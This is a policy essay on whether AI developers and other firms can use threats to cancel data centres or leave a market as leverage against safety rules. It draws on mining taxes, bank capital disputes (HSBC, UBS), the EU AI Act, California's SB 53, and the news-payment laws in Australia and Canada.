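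Suppose an explorer spends A$10 million on a 1-in-20 chance of a mine worth A$300 million. If the government bears 40 percent of the cost and takes 40 percent of the mine, the explorer risks A$6 million for a 1-in-20 chance of A$180 million. The chance of success and the ratio of payoff to outlay are unchanged, and the possible loss is smaller, so a cautious investor should welcome the arrangement. But few explorers are cautious. According to *The power of hope*, industry leaders appealed to the hope of extraordinary returns. An explorer who already imagines owning the A$300 million mine will notice the A$120 million that goes to the government.

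AI safety laws often exempt small companies by setting a threshold for revenue or training compute. The Australian case suggests that a start-up may oppose such a law even if it will probably never reach the threshold, because its founders and investors expect it to become the next OpenAI. Legislators may therefore be wrong to expect start-ups to support the law or at least stay neutral.

### Quiet politics

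The mining companies chose to fight publicly, but Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually does better when an issue gets little public attention. As Bell and Hindmoor quote him, "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

A minister gains little by mastering the details of a technical question that few voters follow, or by opposing an industry over it. Officials need information, and the companies' managers have most of it, so the companies help to write the rule. Once the question becomes a public controversy, expertise counts for less and a minister can lose votes by siding with business. Smith, in *American Business and Political Power*, found a similar pattern in postwar American lawmaking. The issues that unite business, such as tax rates and air pollution,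 also get the most media attention, and business loses on them in the legislature unless the public backs it.

The miners won the fight over the mining tax even though it drew intense public attention. *Industry vs. Government*, a study of the media coverage, shows that the industry itself worked to attract that attention. The miners' win is compatible with Smith's finding because they had persuaded enough of the public. Publicity leaves the decision to voters, so whether it helps or harms a firm depends on whether they support it.

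Companies seem to know this. Bell and Hindmoor (2024) interviewed 25 government relations professionals from large Australian firms, who said they tried to build trust over many years, argued in terms of the public interest and avoided threats. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to describe their work this way. Still, Bell and Hindmoor's conclusion that firms turn to power mostly when persuasion has failed is plausible, and it means we can't infer that firms had no influence on a rule because they made no public threat.

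AI safety requirements are well suited to quiet politics. Whether a law's threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations matters a great deal to a developer but hardly affects voters' daily lives. Developers also know more than anyone else about how to test their models. On Culpepper's account, they should win many of these arguments without mentioning data centres.

### The American backlash against data centres

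Data centres have become a prominent political issue in the United States. In August, Elliott wrote in *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (2026) that Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida were hurrying to join the opposition to them. Less than a year earlier, state leaders of both parties had been clamouring for data centres, offering incentives and promising infrastructure. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes an alliance of conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups, who share worries about water, pollution and farmland.

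Opponents have stopped many projects, although counts differ. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 the next quarter, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a narrower count by the firm Relae, which found 16 cancellations worth $64 billion between July and September, up from seven cancellations a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 by refusing permission or banning data centres through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

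Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher total by early October, while Quaglione's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (2026) cites at least $85 billion over three years. Only some counts include delays, and all rely on announced values, which are a poor guide to what a company would have spent. A developer may also build a rejected project in another county. Opposition has risen, but the dollar figures overstate the investment the country has lost.

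New York went furthest. In June 2026 its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium by executive order. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* says the order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit.

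New York had few data centres to lose, as the headline of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, suggests, but the governor's moratorium still put potential investment at risk. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, though many such requests never lead to a building. The moratorium also seemed likely to cover a $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Hochul was willing to take that risk in an election year, and said she would also try to repeal the industry's sales tax exemptions.

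On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected every measure that would have helped or endorsed a project. A measure tends to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute, so these places are not a random sample. More than half were in Ohio. But a poll found that 71 percent of all Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

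Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres also won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Associated Press' *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters, and that candidates often made them part of a broader message about the cost of living, so it would be a mistake to credit the issue with these victories. Even so, campaigns featured data centres in hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertising, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). The Australian mining industry had used television to make voters afraid of losing investment, whereas American politicians were using it to promise voters less investment.

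### What the backlash means for safety rules

A threat to cancel a data centre is much weaker where voters dislike data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium on them until the legislature could pass restrictions. If a developer refused to build in Texas unless the state dropped a duty to test AI models, the result would be close to what she had campaigned for.

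The effect is weaker in Washington. President Trump still defends data centres, and told reporters in August that as a mayor or governor he "would absolutely want" one. Many governments abroad also want them, and may receive more offers from firms facing hostility in America. The political damage from losing a data centre has therefore fallen most for American states and towns. States can regulate AI models, though towns do not.

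A bigger doubt is whether public anger at data centres will affect safety requirements at all. Hochul's stated reasons for the moratorium were utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty for New Yorkers (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026) cites a Pew Research study in which the leading causes of hostility were the environment, home energy costs and the quality of life nearby. The local ballot measures also dealt with land, power, water and money, but they are weaker evidence because a town could hardly have put the testing of AI models on its ballot.

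If public attention stays on electricity, safety requirements could even become weaker. A governor who makes data centres pay for new power lines, as voters demand, might then want to show the industry some goodwill. Cutting the electricity charge would be front-page news, but few people would notice if the governor raised the threshold in a safety bill so that it covered fewer models. Changing the bill would therefore be politically safer. This trade is hypothetical, but Culpepper's argument gives reason to expect it when the same companies are involved in one issue that the public follows closely and another that it mostly ignores.

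Some signs suggest that the attention could also spread beyond data centres. Pringle reports that analysts expect the Democratic victories to bring more scrutiny of AI companies in general, and that share prices fell on the prospect. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) notes that Meta and OpenAI have spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying against AI regulation, which suggests that they do not expect to win by default. Data Center Watch found opposition groups in 49 states, and people who have spent a year organising against a technology company may be willing to hear other complaints about it. Someone would have to connect the issues, though, because a rancher worried about a well has no particular interest in model evaluations. People would probably make the connection faster after a serious accident involving an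 AI model than through any campaign.

For now, a developer that objects to an American state's safety bill has good reason to make its case in private and not mention data centres in public. A legislator who receives a private threat to withdraw a project has good reason to publish it, because voters may be glad to see the project go. The legislator's advantage may not last. Much of the hostility to data centres is about electricity bills, and Microsoft has promised that its data centres will not raise them. If companies fulfil such promises, voters may again object to losing a data centre.

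## Mutual dependence: what banks' threats to leave show

If a firm leaves a country, the country may lose jobs and tax revenue, but the firm may also lose customers, staff and a friendly regulator. Because of this mutual dependence, the firm's leverage depends on how much it needs the country as well as how much the country needs it. Banking is the closest precedent for AI because the rules that banks fought after 2008 were also safety rules, which governments wrote to stop one bank's failure from damaging the whole economy.

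### Why Wells Fargo took the money and HSBC refused it

*Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) compares how the two governments put public money into banks in October 2008. Both governments wanted healthy banks to take capital along with the weak ones, because a bank that took it alone would have revealed that it was weak.

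On 13 October the American treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a total of $125 billion in government capital. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected that his bank did not need its $25 billion. Paulson warned that if it refused, its regulator might find it short of capital. All nine banks signed that day. The British government had offered capital to eight large lenders five days earlier. HSBC declined and put £750 million of its own money into its British arm. Three weak banks, RBS, Lloyds TSB and HBOS, took £37 billion.

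Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to where the banks made their money. Wells Fargo did nearly all its business in the United States, and JPMorgan earned roughly three-quarters of its revenue there. HSBC made only 35 percent of its 2007 pre-tax profit in Europe, including Britain, and 55 percent in Hong Kong and the rest of Asia-Pacific. In Kalaitzake's summary of the argument, a bank with more profit abroad can more easily ignore a regulator's threats.

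Suppose two banks each earn 100 a year, but one earns 90 of it in the regulator's country and the other earns 20 there. Accepting unwanted capital would cost either bank 5, and a regulator angered by a refusal could destroy a fifth of what the bank earns in the country. The first bank accepts because refusing could cost it 18, while the second refuses because it risks losing only 4. A bank would accept if it earned more than 25 in the country, and that threshold would fall if the capital cost less to accept or the regulator could destroy a larger share of earnings.

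American taxpayers did better than British ones. The US Treasury put about $205 billion into banks through this programme and got back about $227 billion. Britain lost about £10.5 billion on RBS, selling its last shares in May 2025, and made about £0.9 billion on Lloyds, which had absorbed HBOS. Culpepper and Reinke argue that the American government's power over healthy banks gave taxpayers a share of the upside, but that can explain only part of the gap. If HSBC had taken £10 billion at the 12 percent that Britain charged on its preference shares and repaid it after a year, the government would have earned £1.2 billion, much less than the loss on RBS.

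The difference in price also weakens the comparison. The US government charged 5 percent for the first five years, while the British government charged 12 percent and stopped banks from paying ordinary dividends until they had repaid. Some American banks may have signed because the terms were good. Barclays fits the theory less well than HSBC, because it had a large British business and still turned the government down, raising expensive money from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi instead.

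Woll (2016) argues instead that finance is strongest when banks collectively do nothing and leave the government to stabilise the economy. The two explanations are compatible, since HSBC's refusal was one reason the British banks did not act together. But Woll's argument is about the industry as a whole, and explaining why HSBC could stay out of a rescue that Wells Fargo had to join requires something like the profit figures.

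How much a country depends on its banks also matters. Culpepper notes that the larger a country's financial sector was, the more its bailout cost relative to the economy. A government with a large banking industry therefore had more to lose if the banks refused to cooperate.

### HSBC's review of its London headquarters

In April 2015 HSBC announced that it would consider moving its headquarters out of London. It objected mainly to two British policies. The first was the bank levy, an annual tax on banks' balance sheets, which the chancellor, George Osborne, had raised from 0.156 to 0.21 percent the month before. The second was ring-fencing, a legal requirement that the largest banks separate their British retail business from investment banking, so that trading losses could not endanger household deposits.

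By the profit measure HSBC hardly needed Britain. In 2015 it made 84 percent of its pre-tax profit in Asia and 3 percent in Europe. (The European figure is unusually low, partly because it includes the levy itself, about $1.4 billion that year.)

Osborne changed the levy in July 2015, less than three months after the review began. The rate would fall in steps to 0.10 percent in 2021, and from then on British banks would pay only on their British balance sheets. He also introduced an 8 percent surcharge on bank profits above £25 million from January 2016. The Treasury expected the package to raise more money from banks over the next five years. But it moved part of the burden from international banks such as HSBC to banks that earned their profits in Britain, including small lenders that could not move abroad.

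The ring-fencing rules took effect on 1 January 2019, as planned, and HSBC set up a separate retail bank in Birmingham. HSBC's board had voted unanimously in February 2016 to keep the group's headquarters in London.

The difference between the two outcomes makes sense because HSBC could have cut its levy bill by moving to Hong Kong but could not have escaped ring-fencing that way. Before the reform, a bank based in Britain paid the levy on its worldwide balance sheet, while a foreign bank paid only on its British operations. Ring-fencing applied to large retail banks in Britain whoever owned them, so Santander's British bank had to comply although its parent is Spanish.

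Hong Kong was also a worse alternative than HSBC's profits there suggest. The bank's balance sheet was nearly eight times the size of Hong Kong's economy, so investors would have had reason to doubt that the city's government could support the bank in a crisis. HSBC depended on Britain for a credible regulator and central bank.

The threat probably helped to change the tax, given how quickly Osborne reversed direction. But investors were pressing Standard Chartered to leave as well, and the Conservatives had just won an election outright, which may also explain the change. The threat did not change ring-fencing or its starting date.

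The government did weaken another safety rule in those months. Parliament had decided that when a bank broke the rules, the senior manager responsible would have to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In October 2015 the government put the burden of proof back on the regulator. Many banks had objected to the original rule, so it would be wrong to credit HSBC's review with the change, but it is the kind of technical concession one would expect from quiet politics.

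### UBS and the capital behind its foreign subsidiaries

Switzerland's dispute with UBS concerns the core safety rule itself. When Credit Suisse came close to collapse in 2023, the government arranged for UBS to take it over. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), Credit Suisse could not recover unaided partly because it had too little capital behind its foreign subsidiaries. If a subsidiary loses value, its parent bank loses capital.

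The dispute involves two kinds of capital. Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) is mainly shareholders' money and takes losses first. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) consists of bonds that a bank can write off or convert into shares in a crisis. According to UBS (2026), current law requires UBS's parent bank to back its foreign subsidiaries with 45 percent CET1 and 17 percent AT1. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring 100 percent CET1.

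Suppose a subsidiary is worth 100 and the parent has to write off 60. Leaving AT1 aside, the loss uses up the 45 of CET1 behind the subsidiary and takes another 15 from the capital that supports the rest of the bank. With 90 behind the subsidiary, the bank could absorb the loss and have 30 left.

The original proposals would have required UBS to hold up to $26 billion more core capital. Swissinfo reports that UBS had by then raised the possibility of moving its headquarters abroad. Yet its shares closed 3.8 percent higher on the day of the announcement. One analyst thought investors had already priced in the proposals.

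UBS's leaders never clearly threatened in public to leave Switzerland. Brussels Signal (2025) relayed a report that insiders thought it was "two minutes to midnight" in the boardroom debate. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, replied that the government did not decide where UBS had its head office and that such threats were not new. The Daily Upside's *An activist investor called on UBS to leave Switzerland* reports that Cevian, an investor with a 1.4 percent stake, urged the bank to prepare to go. But UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, said in June 2026 that the bank "absolutely" wanted to stay and would "accept and respect" the final decision, according to Swissinfo's *UBS CEO reaffirms bank’s commitment to Switzerland*.

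This arrangement helped UBS because its shareholders could keep the idea of a move alive while Ermotti reassured customers, staff and politicians. But it also made the threat less believable, because nobody with the power to carry it out had publicly committed to doing so. In its April 2026 statement, UBS promised only to evaluate "appropriate measures" to protect its shareholders.

### What Switzerland conceded

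The government kept the 100 percent requirement when it sent the bill to parliament on 22 April 2026, but softened the accompanying rules. It had planned to make banks back software fully with CET1, but instead let them write it off over at most three years. It dropped a similar change for deferred tax assets (future tax savings that a bank counts as assets) and postponed new rules on AT1 bonds. The Federal Council attributed these changes mainly to the public consultation and international standards. Parliament's economic committees had asked for closer alignment with those standards.

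UBS surely influenced that consultation, but fear that the bank would move is only one reason its arguments might have worked. Parliament had earlier been less accommodating. In 2025 the lower house voted 104 to 86 against delaying stricter treatment of software, deferred tax and similar items, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Lawmakers Vote to Move Ahead on Bank Capital Revamp* reports.

The bill allows seven years for the change. That is at most a small concession on timing, because the government had planned a transition of about that length from the start.

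The main requirement nearly failed in parliament. At the end of August 2026 the upper house's economic committee voted 10 to 2 for 50 percent CET1, with AT1 bonds allowed for the rest. UBS estimated that it would need about $13 billion more capital under this plan and could raise all of it as AT1. Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026) reports that Ermotti called the use of AT1 for part of the requirement "bearable". Two days later the full upper house rejected the committee's plan and chose 90 percent CET1 by 29 votes to 16 (vote count from trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026).

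The equivalent committee in the lower house agreed on 24 November, but only by 13 votes to 12. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bakslag för UBS* that a large minority wanted 80 percent and that the committee rejected the government's 100 percent by 17 to 7. The full lower house was due to vote in December. If it chooses another figure, the bill goes back to the upper house and the decision is delayed until 2027.

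The government wanted to raise the CET1 share by 55 percentage points, from 45 to 100 percent. A 90 percent share would keep about four-fifths of that increase, and an 80 percent share a little under two-thirds. The upper house committee's plan would have kept only roughly a tenth. If the 90 percent version passes, opponents will have won a modest reduction in the rule's main requirement and larger concessions on related rules.

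They may still win more, because the lower house committee asked the government to examine another way of valuing foreign subsidiaries, which could reduce the capital UBS needs. The committee's vice-chairman said it was unclear how large the reduction would be. A change in valuation could have a similar effect to a cut from 90 to 80 percent and would attract far less attention.

### How much the rule would cost UBS

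UBS and the Swiss authorities differ widely on how much more capital the bank would need. UBS estimates that it would need about $16 billion in extra CET1 capital under a 90 percent requirement, and in January 2026 it estimated about $23 billion under a 100 percent requirement. The government put the 100 percent figure at about $20 billion, but estimated that UBS would have been only $9 billion short if the rules had applied from the start of 2026. The Swiss National Bank said UBS already had enough capital to meet the full proposal because it held $9 billion in reserve at its Swiss unit.

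UBS's *Banking stability in Switzerland* also gives a figure of $42 billion, which includes capital that UBS needs because it bought Credit Suisse. On the same page, UBS warns that its minimum requirement would be about 50 percent above those in the EU, Britain and the United States. The government replies that the UBS group's CET1 ratio would be 15.5 percent, in line with international competitors. Both can be right, because UBS is comparing legal minimums and the government is comparing what banks hold. A minister who hears a large number from an AI firm should likewise ask which costs come from the new rule and which the firm would face anyway.

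UBS could respond to an expensive rule without moving. Foy (2026), in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?*, describes options from retaining billions in additional capital to shrinking the bank's international business. If UBS shrinks abroad, Switzerland loses some activity, but the risk that the rule is supposed to cover also falls. UBS has also warned that it would charge Swiss customers more for loans, though the government doubts that a competitive market would allow this. Raising prices is still easier than moving a headquarters, so this warning is more believable than talk of leaving.

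UBS is Switzerland's leading bank and calls itself the country's third-largest private employer. To leave, it would need a new home regulator, which might impose costly conditions of its own, and probably a foreign merger partner. Switzerland depends on UBS for credit and jobs, but after 2023 some people there feared that the bank had become too large for the state to rescue, and for them its departure would also have removed that risk.

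The possibility of a move may have made some members of parliament more willing to compromise, though the votes don't prove it. The Social Democrats pushed the other way, hinting that they might demand a referendum if parliament softened the rules. In November Reuters reported that UBS was about to give up the fight. According to Colliander, its shares fell as much as 2.75 percent that day, partly because of the report.

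### How much AI firms need each market

Company filings show roughly how much AI firms depend on different countries. In its accounts for the year to June 2025, Microsoft attributes 51 percent of its $282 billion revenue to the United States but does not list the EU, Britain or smaller markets separately. The estimates below divide the remaining revenue among other countries in proportion to economic size, leaving out China, where American AI firms sell relatively little. Chile is included as an example of a small country that hosts data centres.

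| Market | Share of Microsoft's revenue | Approximate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% (reported) | $145 billion |
| European Union | 15% (estimated) | $43 billion |
| Britain | 3% (estimated) | $8 billion |
| Chile | 0.3% (estimated) | $0.7 billion |

The British figure may be too low. Amazon reported earning about 6 percent of its 2024 revenue in Britain, although most of that came from shopping. Alphabet earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together, which is consistent with an EU share of 15 to 20 percent.

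For OpenAI, user numbers are more informative than profits because the company has been losing money. It told EU regulators that about 120 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. That October, it reported 800 million weekly users worldwide. The first figure is 15 percent of the second, but it counts monthly users of one feature while the second counts weekly users of the whole product, so the EU's true share of users could be quite different.

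At home, then, the large American AI firms are in a similar position to JPMorgan or Wells Fargo, though less extreme. Abroad they look more like HSBC, which earned 35 percent of its profit in Europe and refused the British government's money. Judged by revenue alone, even the EU could not expect the firms to obey it as the American banks obeyed Paulson.

But the cost of a requirement matters as much as the firm's revenue in that market. If Microsoft keeps about a third of its revenue as profit, it makes a profit of roughly $14 billion a year in the EU, $2.7 billion in Britain and $240 million in Chile. Suppose a safety requirement cost it $500 million a year in each place, and it could avoid the cost only by leaving that market. It would stay in the EU and Britain and leave Chile. At $50 million a year, it would stay in all three. A small country can therefore impose a cheap requirement on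 a firm that earns little there, but an expensive one is more likely to make the firm leave.

These sums overstate the stakes in a dispute about AI because they include Windows, office software and games. A firm might withdraw one AI model and keep selling everything else. But a developer may care more about future sales than current ones, and a country that is a small market today could be valuable if its customers adopt AI quickly.

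Microsoft could also drop a data centre in Chile and keep its Chilean customers, so its revenue there helps the government defend a safety requirement only if the government can make sales depend on compliance.

Banks rarely have that freedom, because a bank needs a licence to take deposits and may need a loan from the central bank in a crisis. Paulson's warning to Wells Fargo worked because a regulator could act on it at once. An AI developer can sell subscriptions without a comparable licence and has no central bank to lend to it in an emergency. Its other ties to a country, such as its research staff, are looser. OpenAI paused Stargate UK while expanding its research staff in London, which suggests that it values British researchers whatever happens to its data centre. But researchers can move, and employing them gives a regulator no formal power over the firm.

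Public contracts tie a firm to a country more directly, because the government can refuse to renew them, but they also make the government dependent on the firm. If a health service has built its records system around one company's models, replacing them may take years, and the company knows this when it negotiates. A government that wants to keep its leverage should ideally make sure it can switch suppliers before a dispute starts.

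Revenue also doesn't measure the value of a site with power available soon to a company short of compute. A small host country with such a site can bargain harder than its share of sales suggests, at least until another country offers a similar one.

Banks and AI firms also differ in how much risk a country still faces after a firm carries out its threat. If UBS moved abroad, the Swiss state would no longer be the main backstop for the whole group, although it would still face some risk from the Swiss business. If an AI developer cancels a data centre but keeps selling in the country, the country still faces most of the harm that its safety requirement was meant to prevent.

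## Whether a firm can escape a safety rule by building elsewhere

HSBC could have cut its British tax bill by moving to Hong Kong, but its British retail bank would still have had to comply with ring-fencing. Leaving a country can therefore be avoidance, if it frees the firm from the rule, or reprisal, if the rule still applies and leaving only punishes the government.

### Avoidance and reprisal

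Take again the data centre that would earn a firm £300 million more than its next-best project, and a rule that would cost the firm £400 million. If the rule applies only to data centres in the country, the firm is better off building elsewhere. If it applies to everyone who sells AI models in the country, the firm pays the £400 million wherever it builds, so cancelling the project would only lose it £300 million.

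Suppose the home site is worth *H* to the firm, the best foreign site is worth *A*, and complying with the rule costs *c*. Under a rule about data centres, the firm compares *H* − *c* with *A*, so a high enough cost makes it build abroad. Under a rule about sales, it compares *H* − *c* with *A* − *c*, and the cost cancels out. A firm that says it will cancel its data centre over a sales rule is therefore making a threat in Schelling's sense, because carrying it out would leave the firm worse off, however expensive the rule is. It might still do so to impress other governments.

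Governments can influence which of these situations they face, because they decide what triggers a rule. Farrell and Newman (2015) argue in *Structuring Power* that regulators and businesses fight over firms' exit options, which are not a fixed result of globalisation. A regulator can reduce these options by extending the reach of its own rules or by getting other countries to change theirs. Their examples are privacy law and accounting standards, but the argument fits AI well, since a legislature can often write the same duty with different triggers.

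| What triggers the duty | Example | Does moving a data centre remove the duty? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the market | The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models | No | Withdrawing the model from the EU |
| Developing a model | California's SB 53 | No | Staying below the compute threshold, or perhaps cutting all ties with California |
| Being established in the jurisdiction | Delaware's and California's supervision of charities | No | Moving the organisation and its assets, if the authorities allow it |
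| Operating a data centre there | Energy reporting for data centres in the EU | Yes | Building elsewhere |

### Rules about supplying the market

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The duties apply wherever the model was trained, so a developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Paris has all of them. A developer that trained a model in France but offered it only outside the EU would probably have none, because the Act excludes most research and development before a model reaches the market.

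The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever its data centres are. A developer that cancels a French data centre therefore keeps all the same duties, so a threat to cancel because of these rules is only a threat of retaliation. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not change this condition.

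The Act's preamble applies the same reasoning to copyright. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, a provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trains its models, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that this passage explicitly covers the copyright policy but not the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data. Article 2 still applies that duty to any provider on the EU market.

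British copyright law, by contrast, covers copying that takes place in Britain. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped the main training claim in its London lawsuit against the developer Stability AI, because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. A firm can avoid a rule like this by training elsewhere. That makes copyright a more believable reason than safety law for keeping a training site out of Britain, though Stargate UK was not meant for training.

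Market rules also have gaps. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites an argument that companies will probably exploit the EU AI Act's geographical scope to keep serving EU customers while avoiding its requirements. One possible gap is in Article 2. Its clause on foreign AI whose output is used in the EU refers only to systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models inside them. A developer might sell its model to an independent company abroad, which would then serve European customers. Whether this would work is a legal question that depends on contracts, not on where data centres are built.

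The cost of a market rule also doesn't always cancel out the way it does in the formula. If a rule is expensive enough to make a developer stop selling in a country, a data centre built to serve customers there loses much of its purpose, so a warning that the investment is at risk could be an honest forecast. Authorities can also seize local property if a firm refuses to pay a fine, which gives firms a small reason to build elsewhere. But a firm that wants to keep its European customers gains little by avoiding European property, because the Commission can also order a model's recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

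### Rules about developing a model

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above its compute threshold. It has no clause about where the computing takes place, so a developer cannot escape it by training in Nevada. America's three largest AI data centres are already outside California, in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas.

SB 53 applies when a developer trains a model, so some of its duties cover models that the developer never sells. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own American staff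 could avoid the EU's rules for that model, but not SB 53.

Read literally, SB 53 would bind even a developer in Paris with no staff or customers in California. American courts might not accept that, because the US Constitution limits state laws that have effects in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from the industry group American Innovators Network, concludes that such practical effects elsewhere are not enough to invalidate a law, but that a state may exceed its powers if it regulates conduct wholly outside its borders, especially if the conduct does no harm within the state.

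That limit would not much help a developer that moved only its computers, because a company with offices in San Francisco and millions of Californian users has many other connections to the state. The developer might have a better case if it also moved its staff and blocked those users, but the state could reply that a model capable of a large cyberattack endangers Californians wherever its developer is.

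A cheaper way for a developer to try to escape SB 53 is to argue over its definitions, which is the kind of quiet politics Culpepper described. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until June 2026 on who should count as a frontier developer. The department must recommend whether to update the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

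### Rules about data centres

Some rules do depend on where a data centre is. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report energy use and other figures for each data centre in the EU whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. It does not require reports for a site in Morocco. Reporting costs little, so this requirement will hardly affect where firms build, but a strict limit on electricity use could.

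The directive is an energy rule, but a security rule can have the same trigger, as Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does in the version introduced in November 2025. The bill covers most British data centres of at least one megawatt and requires their operators to manage security risks and report serious incidents. If an operator says that a duty like this will make it build in another country, the government has to check the figures, because the operator could avoid the duty by doing so.

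Even security rules can apply regardless of where a data centre is built. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them against theft as a condition of selling them in the EU, whether the servers are in Dublin or Dallas. Because the duty is tied to sales, developers have no incentive to move their servers to avoid it. But European inspectors cannot walk into a building in Dallas, so they have to rely on documents, outside auditors or the American authorities. A government that wants its own inspectors on the site needs a rule that applies to the site, and has to accept that some operators may build elsewhere to avoid it.

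### Google and Meta in Australia and Canada

If a duty applies only to firms that supply the market, a firm can avoid it by withdrawing its service. Google and Meta have both threatened to do this, and Meta has done it.

In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would have "no real choice" but to withdraw its search engine if a proposed law on payments for news went ahead. Under the law, platforms designated by the treasurer would have to bargain with news publishers, and an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' offers if they could not agree. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that Australia did not respond to threats, and Microsoft offered its own search engine, Bing, as a replacement. Google stayed and signed deals with several large publishers in February.

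Facebook, now Meta, went further and blocked news in Australia on 18 February. It also blocked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Five days later the government agreed to amend the bill. Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider the platform's existing deals with publishers and give it a month's notice. Parliament passed the law on 25 February, and Facebook restored news the next day.

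The government got the payments it wanted, as both companies paid publishers through private deals. The companies avoided having an arbitrator set the price, because the treasurer never designated either of them. The threat had little bearing on investment. In November 2021, ten months after talking about withdrawing its main product, Google announced that it would invest A$1 billion in Australia over five years, partly in cloud infrastructure.

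The threat worked out differently in Canada, which kept its law but got money only from Google, not Meta. The Online News Act, passed in June 2023, applied to large platforms that made news available, so a platform could avoid it by dropping news. Meta did this on 1 August 2023, and Canadian publishers lost their readers on Facebook. Two years later it was still blocking news on Facebook and Instagram. Google said it would remove links to Canadian news too, but in November 2023 it settled for C$100 million a year, well below the C$172 million the government had estimated.

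Google and Meta probably behaved differently because news mattered more to Google. Meta said that news made up less than 4 percent of what Australians saw in their Facebook feeds, whereas a search engine that cannot find news is noticeably worse. Meta could remove the part of its service that triggered the duty and keep the rest. Withdrawing the whole service, as Google had threatened to do in Australia, would have been far more expensive.

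Australia seems to have drawn this conclusion after Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals with news publishers there. In December the government proposed a charge that large platforms would pay whether or not they carried news, so they could no longer avoid paying by dropping it. Platforms that paid publishers would be charged less. This is what Farrell and Newman mean by reshaping exit options, and it took the Australian government almost four years to propose it.

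An AI developer could try a tactic like Meta's by withholding its newest model from a country while continuing to sell an older one there. Meta defeated the purpose of Canada's law by dropping news, because Canada wanted publishers to be paid. But a government that requires testing wants to keep untested models away from its citizens, and withholding the model achieves much of that aim. The country still loses the model's benefits and remains exposed to attacks by people who use the model abroad.

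### Sam Altman's remark about leaving the EU

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of AI regulation, called this attempted blackmail. Two days after his own remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave".

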